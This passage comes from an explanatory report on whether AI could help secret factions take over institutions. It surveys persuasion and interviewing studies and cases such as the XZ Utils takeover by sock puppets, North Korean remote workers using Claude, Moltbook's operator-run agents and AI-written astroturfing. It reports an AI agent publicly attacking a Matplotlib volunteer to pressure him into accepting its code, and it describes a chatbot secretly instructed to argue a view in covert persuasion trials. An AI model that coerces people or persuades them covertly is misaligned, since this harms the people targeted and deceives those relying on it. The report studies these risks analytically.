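Neither experiment tested the kind of knowledge a good recruiter has after working beside someone for two years, and a profile with six entries is a poor substitute for it. Research on personalised messages is also thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly personalised its messages.

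AI has also beaten expert human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of people, including debaters, across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. They gave many of the human persuaders cash prizes of up to £1,000 and paid the debaters to research the issues in advance.

| Human persuaders | Points by which AI moved opinion further |
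|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The result applies to text and may not carry over to conversation in person, such as a recruiter's chat with someone after a branch meeting, because nobody can speak that fast.

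Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A faction that won people over with one chat each in January would have lost most of them by an annual meeting in the autumn.

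### From agreeing to acting

A faction needs people to act, and a change in their opinions is a poor predictor of whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition, using their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI model for about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

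The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and weak in the second. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among techniques such as appealing to emotion and making a concrete plan, raised signing by 24 points.

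Opinion moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. The rise in signing is closer to what a faction wants. The entrists Campbell and McIlroy describe looked for sympathisers first, and a recruiter with a list of sympathisers needs somebody to get them to act.

But signing a petition takes a minute and doesn't put anyone's job at risk. In the last of the experiments with human experts, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

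AI did much worse when the sums mattered to people. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to borrowers behind on consumer loans and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Handing the case to a human after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suspect that a promise to an AI feels less binding.

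The callers used voice technology from before the spring of 2025, which has since improved, and people may dislike debt collectors of any kind. Still, the study is more relevant to a secret faction than any petition experiment, because a debtor has to give something up to keep a promise to pay, just as a recruit does to keep a promise of silence.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these experiments except the debt collection study paid people to have the conversation, whereas a real recruiter has to start it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to bring up the subject itself. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited 3,160 American voters to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly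 instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by roughly 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

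Repetition didn't seem to help. Participants who gave the chatbot the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, they also rated theirs as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild, and participants knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material. A faction member also has better opportunities to raise the subject than a chatbot, because colleagues expect one another to talk about who should be the next treasurer. Even so, the result casts doubt on one easy way to recruit people, because hints subtle enough to escape notice barely change anyone's mind. A direct appeal that works gives the listener something to report.

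### Interviewing applicants for real jobs

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviewers in a large trial with real job applicants. They worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines, and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

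Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73 per cent got an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those whom humans interviewed. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) gives a newer figure of 18 per cent for retention. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

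The absolute difference is about one extra offer per hundred applicants, and the extra offers seem to have gone to mid-ranked candidates. Among applicants who came in person, recruiters gave fewer of the AI's interviewees the lowest of three scores and more of them the middle one, but the share with the top score was the same. The AI covered the required topics a little more reliably, which probably helped some adequate candidates whom a hurried recruiter would have missed. A faction that wants five exceptional people would gain little from this.

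The AI also did not save the company time overall. Interviews happened sooner, but recruiters then took longer to review conversations they had not been part of. Among successful remote applicants, the typical wait between interview and offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, and the whole process went from 19 days to 22. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview in a low-wage market costs about $2.50 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.00, depending on the supplier. In a secret faction, only members who already know the plan could do this reviewing, and their time is what the faction lacks most.

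Applicants mostly accepted AI interviews. Given a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI, though those who did had somewhat lower test scores. Five per cent of the AI's interviewees ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7 per cent had technical problems. People are less patient with longer interviews. *Better Together* (2025) tested AI interviews of 30 to 40 minutes for real vacancies, and only 1,108 of the 4,323 invited applicants completed one.

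All of these people wanted a job and knew what the interview was for, so they had every reason to answer questions about their experience. The employer could also check much of what they said. When a secret faction sounds someone out, that person doesn't know what the questions are for, and a planted informer would have prepared answers.

### Reading people's politics, identity and honesty

AI can often infer facts about people from what they write. In a 2023 experiment, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the posts of several hundred Reddit users and asked it to guess attributes such as their location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) extended this to politics, using GPT-4o and a much smaller model on tens of thousands of texts from Reddit and a debating site, some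 about politics and some about other subjects.

Political leaning is easier to predict than willingness to join a secret faction, because almost everyone has a leaning and very few people would join. A model can also learn to recognise conservatives from millions of examples, but nobody has a comparable collection of texts by people who later proved to be loyal conspirators.

Models can sometimes work out who an anonymous writer is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tried to match accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to profiles on LinkedIn, where people use their real names. At a threshold where 99 per cent of matches were correct, the AI found 45.1 per cent of the true matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method. On a harder task, linking the accounts of people who had posted in different film forums on Reddit, it found only 2.8 per cent. Success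 depends heavily on how much people reveal about themselves. The same ability would help an institution find out whether several new members are one person using fake identities.

Honesty is much harder to judge. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies with over 24,000 unaided human judges. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of true statements. In 2025 David Markowitz and Timothy Levine ran a series of similar tests on AI models. In the best-known result, the AI correctly identified 86 per cent of lies but only 20 per cent of true statements, because it labelled nearly everything a lie.

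Suppose that 10 of 100 would-be recruits are lying about their loyalty. Human judges as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's would accept 60 people, about 5 of them liars. An AI with the error rates that Markowitz and Levine reported would accept only 19, one or two of them liars. The faction would learn little from either screening, because the share of liars among those accepted falls only from 10 per cent to about 9 with the human judges and to between 7 and 8 with the AI. The AI would also turn away four-fifths of the honest recruits.

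Voice agents can also fail to act on a speaker's tone. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four leading systems on calls in which the speaker's tone contradicted the words. According to the paper's summary, which appears in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, all four acted on the words. They approved money transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices, and enrolled people whose agreement was plainly sarcastic. An experienced recruiter would treat fear in a person's voice as a reason to stop, even if the person said yes, because frightened people are the most likely to confess.

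One planned trial came closer to the question of reliability. Huang and Schmacker (2024), in *Can AI help people assess the trustworthiness of promises?*, registered a field experiment with a debt collection agency in the Philippines. When a debtor promised over the phone to start paying, the agent would judge whether the promise would hold, and some agents would have an AI model's prediction to help them. A major strength of the design is that the agency can observe whether the debtor pays. But this kind of prediction relies heavily on past cases, and a new faction has nothing like the agency's records of thousands of kept and broken promises.

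### Reaching agreement and dividing the work

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known test of AI as a mediator. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a divisive question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would accept, the members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and group members' views tended to be closer together afterwards.

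A preference of 56 to 44 is a modest lead over mediators who were themselves ordinary participants. The system's main advantage is that it can read a thousand submissions as easily as five, so it could help a large, scattered membership settle on a common position. That would be as useful to an honest party conference as to a faction. Nobody in the experiment had to act on the agreed statement, give up an ambition for it or trust the others to keep to it. Factions, including that of Umran, Jadid and Assad, have tended to break up over those things rather than for lack of a well-drafted compromise.

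In late 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues tested how well AI agents work together without people, comparing single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team structure and task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 80 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Models have improved considerably since then, so the exact figures are out of date, but the same pattern seems plausible for a faction's work. Agents could easily divide up the routine work that kept Militant's organisers busy, but a team would probably do worse than a single agent at planning how to win a particular committee over three years, because each step depends on earlier ones.

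### How large a committed minority has to be

The voting formulas hold everybody's opinions fixed, so they can't show whether a determined group would change what the others do. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. Group members played in changing pairs, in which both partners saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used the same alternative.

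When these committed members made up less than about a quarter of the group, the group kept the old name. At about a quarter or above, most of the others switched. In one case, a single additional person seems to have caused the switch.

In an institution with 1,000 members, a quarter is 250 people. By the earlier arithmetic, 63 people voting as a bloc could almost always outvote 1,000 indifferent colleagues, so changing a custom takes about four times as many people as winning a vote. Change was easy in the experiment because nobody cared which name won and everyone earned more by matching, whereas trade unionists who dislike a proposal have a reason to hold out. In another way it was harder, because the committed members couldn't argue their case as real activists can. The 25 per cent figure is best taken as a rough guide for conventions that people follow mainly because others do, such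 as who speaks first at meetings or which candidates seem respectable.

AI could supply the minority needed to reach this threshold. If most of an online project's discussion happens between accounts whose owners nobody has met, a few people with sock puppets might look like a quarter of the membership. No experiment has tried this on a community whose members have known each other for years.

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues played a similar naming game with groups made up entirely of language models. The models settled on shared names without central direction, and a committed minority of agents could overturn them. The share needed ranged from a few per cent of the group to more than half, depending on the model and on which name was already established. The agents and the game were simple, but if an institution's members begin to delegate routine decisions to AI agents, a faction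 might need far fewer than a quarter of those agents, and the members could not easily find out how few.

### Loyalty under risk

The support for AI is uneven across a faction's five jobs:

| Job | Support from experiments | What the experiments leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and approaching recruits | Strong for persuasion in text, fair for inferring politics | Costly or risky commitments |
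| Vetting | Good for screening job applicants, poor for detecting lies | Loyalty over years |
| Coordination | Fair for drafting agreed positions and for work that splits into parts | Whether people keep to what they agreed |
| Winning posts | Indirect, from petitions and naming games | Any contest for a real office |
| Staying hidden | None, and users partly noticed covert persuasion | Whether people report an approach |

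No study has measured whether people keep a group's secret when they could profit by revealing it or suffer for keeping it. Staying in a call-centre job for one month is a poor proxy for that kind of loyalty. Wolfe, the Scientologist typist, lied to a grand jury after his arrest, and the Guardian's Office could not have predicted this from an interviewer's score on a scale of 1 to 3.

Researchers could ethically test how well AI interviews select people who keep secrets by using volunteers who know the experiment is about secrecy and can leave at any time. Each volunteer would join a team with a harmless secret, such as its bid in an auction for a modest prize. Some teams would choose their members by AI interview, others by human interview, personal recommendation or at random. Over several weeks, the researchers would offer each member increasing sums of money to pass the secret to a rival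 team. They could compare how many people accepted under each method and check whether the interviewers' ratings had predicted who would. With 400 people chosen by each method, a difference between 20 per cent and 12 per cent accepting would be about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

Such an experiment couldn't reproduce the fear of losing a career, so it wouldn't give the true value of p, the yearly chance in Grimes's model that one person reveals the secret. It could show whether AI selection lowers that chance more than random selection does, and how it compares with a friend's recommendation. If people chosen by AI revealed the secret as often as people chosen at random, fast interviewing would only help a faction recruit strangers it can't rely on.

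The same volunteers could help with a second measurement, which institutions would find at least as useful. In a mock club with its own rules and officers, either a person or an AI would invite some members to join a secret caucus, and the researchers would count how many told the officers. Small differences in this rate matter a great deal to anyone who contacts many people. If 2 per cent of people report an approach, a recruiter who contacts five people has a 10 per cent chance of being reported, while one who contacts a hundred has an 87 per cent chance.

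## Infiltration and AI use already on record

An infiltrator who recruits nobody avoids the risk of being reported by a recruit. He can invent the colleagues he needs instead, which is easiest in online projects, where people often know one another only by their screen names. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody used invented colleagues to take over a widely used software project, before AI agents could have done much of the work.

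### XZ Utils and its invented users

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that most versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin maintained it without pay and had the final say over changes to its code. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless correction to the project's mailing list, and more followed.

In emails collected in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining in April 2022 that Tan's contributions were taking too long to be accepted, and a "Dennis Ens" soon joined in. Collin apologised and explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens replied that Collin should be aware of his limits and suggested handing part of the work to somebody else. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. By December 2022, 14 months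 after his first contribution, Tan could alter the code directly.

Tan published a first release in March 2023 and kept doing maintenance work. In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor inside files that looked like test data. On affected systems, it would have let the attacker run any command on a server without logging in.

Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked databases, so they probably belonged to sock puppets. Another suspected sock puppet, "Hans Jansen", contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, and returned in March 2024 to urge the developers of Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt the latest release. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind these names.

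Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by luck when he noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much computing power. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a login attempt took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it, and added that he was not a security researcher. By then, 33 days had passed since the first compromised release, which had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux. Haste may have made the attacker careless. CyberScoop reports signs that Tan rushed the last months because a planned change to another program would have made the backdoor useless.

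The affair fits the definition of covert capture, since Tan gained lasting control through the project's own procedures while several apparently separate people worked toward the same goal. The project was an unusually easy target because Tan had to win over one exhausted man rather than a committee. Control of the project was only a means of breaking into other people's computers.

Investigators have reported no sign that AI played any part. An AI agent could now easily write Tan's corrections and Kumar's complaints, but it probably couldn't have won Collin's trust much sooner, because he was judging a record of work that built up over months. AI is more likely to increase the number of attempts. Someone who once had time to run one such identity might now run fifty, each in a different project, and see which maintainers give way.

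Those maintainers are already under strain. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes full of AI-written security reports that lack detail and often identify no real error. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program for operating AI agents, published an article attacking a volunteer for the charting library Matplotlib who had rejected its code. The programmer Willison (2026) described this as an attempt to coerce the volunteer into approving the code by publicly attacking his reputation. The attempt failed, and nothing suggests that the agent's owner wanted to control the project. But the agent put the same sort of pressure on a maintainer as Kumar had, though more clumsily.

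### The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia

The editors of each language edition of Wikipedia elect their own volunteer administrators, who can delete pages and block editors. From at least 2011 until 2020, a group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition. Under them, articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia during the Second World War, and misrepresented its concentration camp at Jasenovac.

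The administrators needed no technology beyond the standard tools of their role. They blocked editors who objected, so those editors could no longer contest the articles or vote. Votes on a small Wikipedia may attract only a few dozen people. By the bloc arithmetic, about 13 people who always vote together would nearly always win alongside 40 indifferent voters, and fewer would be enough once the strongest opponents had gone.

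Croatian newspapers exposed the problem in 2013, and the education minister told students not to rely on the site, but the administrators stayed in control for another seven years. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, normally leaves each edition to govern itself, so removing the administrators was up to the editors they had not blocked. Late in 2020, editors from across Wikimedia's projects banned the group's best-known member from all the projects. In 2021, the Foundation published an outside expert's inquiry, which found that the group had intentionally distorted articles and abused its powers to keep control.

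The group was only partly concealed. Everyone could see who the administrators were and what they wrote, but outsiders could not easily see how far they acted together. Like Militant, the group survived exposure because those who knew about it lacked either the power or the will to act. AI might have helped it rewrite articles faster, but its control came from a few positions and the votes that protected them.

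### North Korean workers in remote jobs

North Korea has placed thousands of its citizens in remote jobs at foreign companies, mostly as programmers, under false identities. They earn wages for their government, and some also steal data or extort their employers. In 2024 a United Nations panel estimated the income at $250 million to $600 million a year. The workers don't try to run the companies, so this is infiltration for money and access rather than covert capture. But it is a very large test of whether AI can help people pass an institution's vetting.

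American prosecutors have mostly caught the workers' helpers. Christina Chapman ran company laptops in her Arizona home so that workers controlling them from abroad seemed to be in the United States. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. According to prosecutors, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in over $17 million. A few weeks before her sentencing, the Justice Department had announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. In November 2025, it announced five more guilty pleas, in cases that affected over 136 companies.

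The security firm CrowdStrike found that North Korean workers had got into more than 320 companies in the year to mid-2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. These figures overlap, and some of the growth may be because employers had learned what to look for.

Chapman's scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, mostly before ChatGPT existed, so the basic method worked without it. AI later changed who could do the job. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the daily work at large American technology companies. Some of them apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. According to Anthropic, the regime used to spend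 years training such workers, which limited how many it could send. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to mass-produce tailored résumés and to write messages recruiting people to host laptops.

The work divides roughly as follows:

| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Writes résumés and employment histories, alters photographs | Steal, borrow or buy real identities |
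| Interviews and tests | Suggests answers, solves coding problems, sometimes disguises a face | Appear on camera and speak |
| Daily work | Writes code, translates and drafts messages | Attend meetings and keep the stories consistent |
| Location and pay | Very little | Receive laptops, open bank accounts and move the money |

Neither the AI companies nor the prosecutors have shown how many of these workers would have failed without AI. Each AI company sees only how people use its own products. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a firm that trains other companies' staff in security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check. He had used a real American's identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. The firm caught him because his new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived.

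AI's help with the daily work is what would be most useful to a faction. The Scientologists in Operation Snow White spent weeks looking for someone both loyal enough to spy and employable at the tax office. If AI can do much of a technical job, a faction can worry less about skill and choose from a wider pool of people for loyalty, though this doesn't help it find out who is loyal. North Korea has less need to know, because it can punish a worker's family, which no ordinary faction can do.

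The scheme also depends on people whom AI has not replaced. It connected hundreds of employers to Chapman's home, where FBI agents found more than 90 laptops. Relying on one location makes the scheme vulnerable, because discovering it can expose many placements at once.

### Moltbook and its operators

On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, one person could look like a crowd by running many agents. The site soon claimed 1.5 million agents. Some appeared to found a religion or declare humanity obsolete, and prominent technologists took this for spontaneous behaviour. The security firm Wiz then found that the site had left its database unprotected. The data showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran all the agents, an average of 88 each, as Li recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026).

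Li tried to work out which agents were acting without human prompting. Most of them used software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, whereas people give instructions at irregular times. For every agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent whose gaps average four hours and typically vary by one hour scores 0.25. Of 9,838 agents, 15 per cent scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous. Another 55 per cent scored above 1, which suggests people were prompting them, and the remaining 30 per cent could have been either.

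The site's 44-hour closure provided a check on the method, because every owner had to log in again afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 88 per cent had irregular timing. This supports the method, but attentive owners would come back first whether or not they dictated the posts. Promotional wording, which Li expected to be another sign of human involvement, showed no relation to timing. The 55 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many agents had hands-on owners, but weaker evidence of who wrote the posts.

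The evidence that some operators ran many accounts is firmer. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments Li collected, often less than a second apart. After the site intervened, their share fell to 0.5 per cent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found one operation that posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names, and a family of 141 accounts whose names differed only by a number. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts a minute. The site asked agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but people could solve it by hand or with a language model, then post through an agent's account.

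Estimates of the share of agents that were coordinated differ widely. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of 27,269 agents over nine days. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) flagged 66.1 per cent in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, which covered the site until March. They counted any agent that met at least one of four criteria, such as posting in bursts or at the same moment as others. This rule catches many innocent accounts. If each criterion independently flagged one innocent agent in ten, 34 per cent of innocent agents would be flagged. The lower figure is probably closer to the true share, although Zhang and colleagues may have missed careful operators.

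Moltbook had no offices to win and no decisions worth controlling, and much of the coordinated posting was spam, some of it promoting cryptocurrency. Still, it shows how a voting bloc can need fewer people when an institution counts accounts. The 200 votes that a faction needs alongside 10,000 indifferent voters could all come from one person with 200 accounts, who would not have to tell anyone else.

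The puppets were much worse at forming relationships. Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents that Zhang and colleagues studied had replied to each other, and Lu and colleagues found that 93.5 per cent of posts got no reply at all. Kumar and Ens needed few messages because they answered Collin personally and pressed him about what worried him. The persuasion experiments showed that agents can hold conversations like that, but Moltbook's operators mostly used them to produce large numbers of posts. Other researchers expect future "swarms" of agents to be more convincing.

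### Real supporters with AI-written words

Campaigners can also use software to write messages for real people to post. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser issues one instruction, and software turns it into many different messages, each suited to a particular supporter's background and way of writing. The supporters post them under their own names. Varying the messages removes the identical wording that exposed older campaigns.

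Kunst and colleagues trace the practice to Act.IL, an app that directed volunteers to post pro-Israel messages until 2022. A newer product, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each user and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates propaganda for them. They also describe campaigns about Hong Kong's protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. AdExchanger's *AI-Powered Astroturfing; ‘Vote’ Is A Four-Letter Word* (2024) mentions an app called Impact, which pointed supporters to a post and gave them AI-written replies to leave under it. It is well established that these tools exist, but not what effects they have. Kunst and colleagues did not measure any effects, and they treat the companies' advertising as evidence of what the products are meant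 to do, not of what customers did with them.

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted on fees meant to shift buyers from gas heaters to electric ones. The board usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but more than 20,000 messages opposing the fees arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5, so the result would have been reversed if two members had switched sides.

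Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, has a headline stronger than its evidence, because nobody has established what AI did in the campaign. CiviClick offers AI help with writing letters, but its chief executive attributed the volume of comments to "grueling" outreach to over half a million people. When the agency's staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written, five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages. That is alarming, but the sample is so small that the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, even if those five were representative. Environmental groups have since pressed officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake, according to Canary Media.

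The board also had other reasons to reject the fees. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed them, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, but its spokeswoman would not comment on whether they had. The vote was close and the messages may have changed the outcome, but the published facts don't establish whether they did.

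The other campaign, in Knox County, Tennessee, failed to save the county's contract with Flock, which supplied its licence-plate cameras. In July 2026 a new non-profit, Neighbors for Strong Communities, texted residents about the cameras and offered to use AI to draft an email to officials. Sledge (2026) reports in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that one recipient noticed the tool supplied text only to people who said they supported the cameras. She wrote her own email instead, telling her representatives and a local blog about the campaign. In August the county commission voted to cancel the contract. The non-profit says on its website that it designed the campaign independently and that Flock contributed its knowledge of public safety technology.

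Like a voting bloc, these campaigns mislead an institution about how many people reached a view independently. A faction could use them to convince board members that their constituents were angry. But the campaigns depend on contacting many people, and the Knox County campaign shows how quickly one of those people can draw public attention to the contact itself. The campaigns also don't put anyone in office. The Los Angeles board kept all its members, so a campaigner who wanted another decision from them would have had to start again.

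### Extremists and chatbots

Extremist groups have recruited in secret for decades and have good reason to try AI, but their documented uses of it so far are mostly translation and propaganda. Yeo (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Recruit* that al-Furqan, a media outlet of the Islamic State (IS), appears to have used AI in 2023 to transcribe and translate the announcement of a new leader. IS has also broadcast news in several languages with AI-generated presenters, and far-right extremists have produced racist memes with image generators.

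A movement used to need someone it trusted to translate its texts. Aman Abdurrahman, who founded an Indonesian group that supports IS, built his reputation by translating Arabic texts in prison in the early 2010s, and many Indonesian radicals joined after reading his translations. Software can now do the translating, but it doesn't provide the standing that Abdurrahman gained from the work, which was part of the reason his readers followed him.

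Yeo finds no evidence that any group has organised the use of chatbots to radicalise people. The known cases involve individuals using ordinary commercial chatbots. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that encouraged him. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to IS after long exchanges with chatbots. Yeo judges that the chatbots reinforced beliefs these people already held, because such products tend to agree with their users.

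No recruiter took part in those conversations, and the chatbots put nobody in touch with an organisation. By contrast, Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian in Syria, ran a Telegram group for IS around 2015, became a minor celebrity among IS sympathisers and reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in a 2016 bomb attack on a Malaysian bar. Yeo expects AI agents to take over some of this work eventually, by finding vulnerable people and approaching them through false identities. A violent group can make use of a stranger who acts alone after reading its propaganda, but a faction inside a union needs people who will attend meetings for years.

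### Governments that screen for opinions

Governments have shown the most interest in using AI to judge what people believe. They already have power over the people they screen, so they can act on weak evidence that would be of little use to a secret faction.

The best-documented case comes from American immigration control. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a program called Giant Oak Search Technology to look for online posts "derogatory" to the United States, according to internal records that the news site 404 Media published in 2023. The program ranked people by score, and analysts marked its results as relevant or not.

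In March 2025 State Department officials told reporters that they would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of apparent supporters of Hamas. At a trial that July, a Department of Homeland Security official testified that analysts had worked through a list of some 5,000 names and written between 100 and 200 reports. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. People had thus done much of the selection, with activists supplying names and officials deciding whom to act against. The testimony did not establish what AI had contributed. In September a federal judge ruled that the government's campaign against these students and academics violated their right to free speech.

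The evidence about screening government employees is weaker. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the agency denied it. In 2022 a state research institute in Hefei, China, announced software that could supposedly use party members' faces and brain activity to judge how well they were absorbing political education. The institute soon deleted the announcement, and there is no public evidence that the software worked.

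None of these programmes has published an error rate, which is a serious omission because when few of the people screened are real targets, most of those flagged may be false positives. A government can question or deport everyone on its list and accept the injustice, but a faction that revealed itself to everyone on a similar list would soon be exposed.

Such screening would be most useful to a faction that already controlled an institution. The leaders of a captured ministry could order an AI review of staff messages, present it as a security measure and use the results to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Jadid could make such decisions about the Syrian officer corps only with the help of colleagues who knew the officers personally.

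### No confirmed case by December 2026

None of these court cases, company reports, platform studies or news investigations confirms that a hidden faction had used AI to capture an institution by December 2026. But they aren't a systematic search for such cases. They focused on fraud, spam, propaganda or terrorism, and Yeo's negative finding covers only extremists' use of chatbots. They could easily have missed an AI-assisted takeover of a housing association or a union branch.

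AI agents that can carry out long tasks have also been widely available for only about two years, and the known factions usually took much longer to gain control. Grimes's model gives a rough idea of how little the lack of known cases proves. At the FBI-laboratory leak rate, a faction of 63 people has about a 3 per cent chance of exposure in two years. If 30 such factions had started work two years ago, there would be a 40 per cent chance that none had been exposed. If AI had let each faction operate with only 20 people, that chance would be 75 per cent.

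If a thousand factions of 63 had started at the same time, about 30 would have been exposed by now, and some of those would probably have made the news. So if the leak rate is anywhere near right, the lack of a known case is some evidence against a very large number of AI-assisted captures, but it can't rule out a few dozen.

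## Threat analyses and a worked estimate of the cost

Two years of records can't show what AI agents might do for a faction over ten years. Threat analysts try to look further ahead by asking what the tools can do, or may soon do, and how a small group could use them. Most have written about coups, terrorism and election interference rather than unions or charities, but much of their reasoning still applies, because a coup plotter and a party faction both have to find people, trust them and keep them quiet.

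### Finding partners and checking promises

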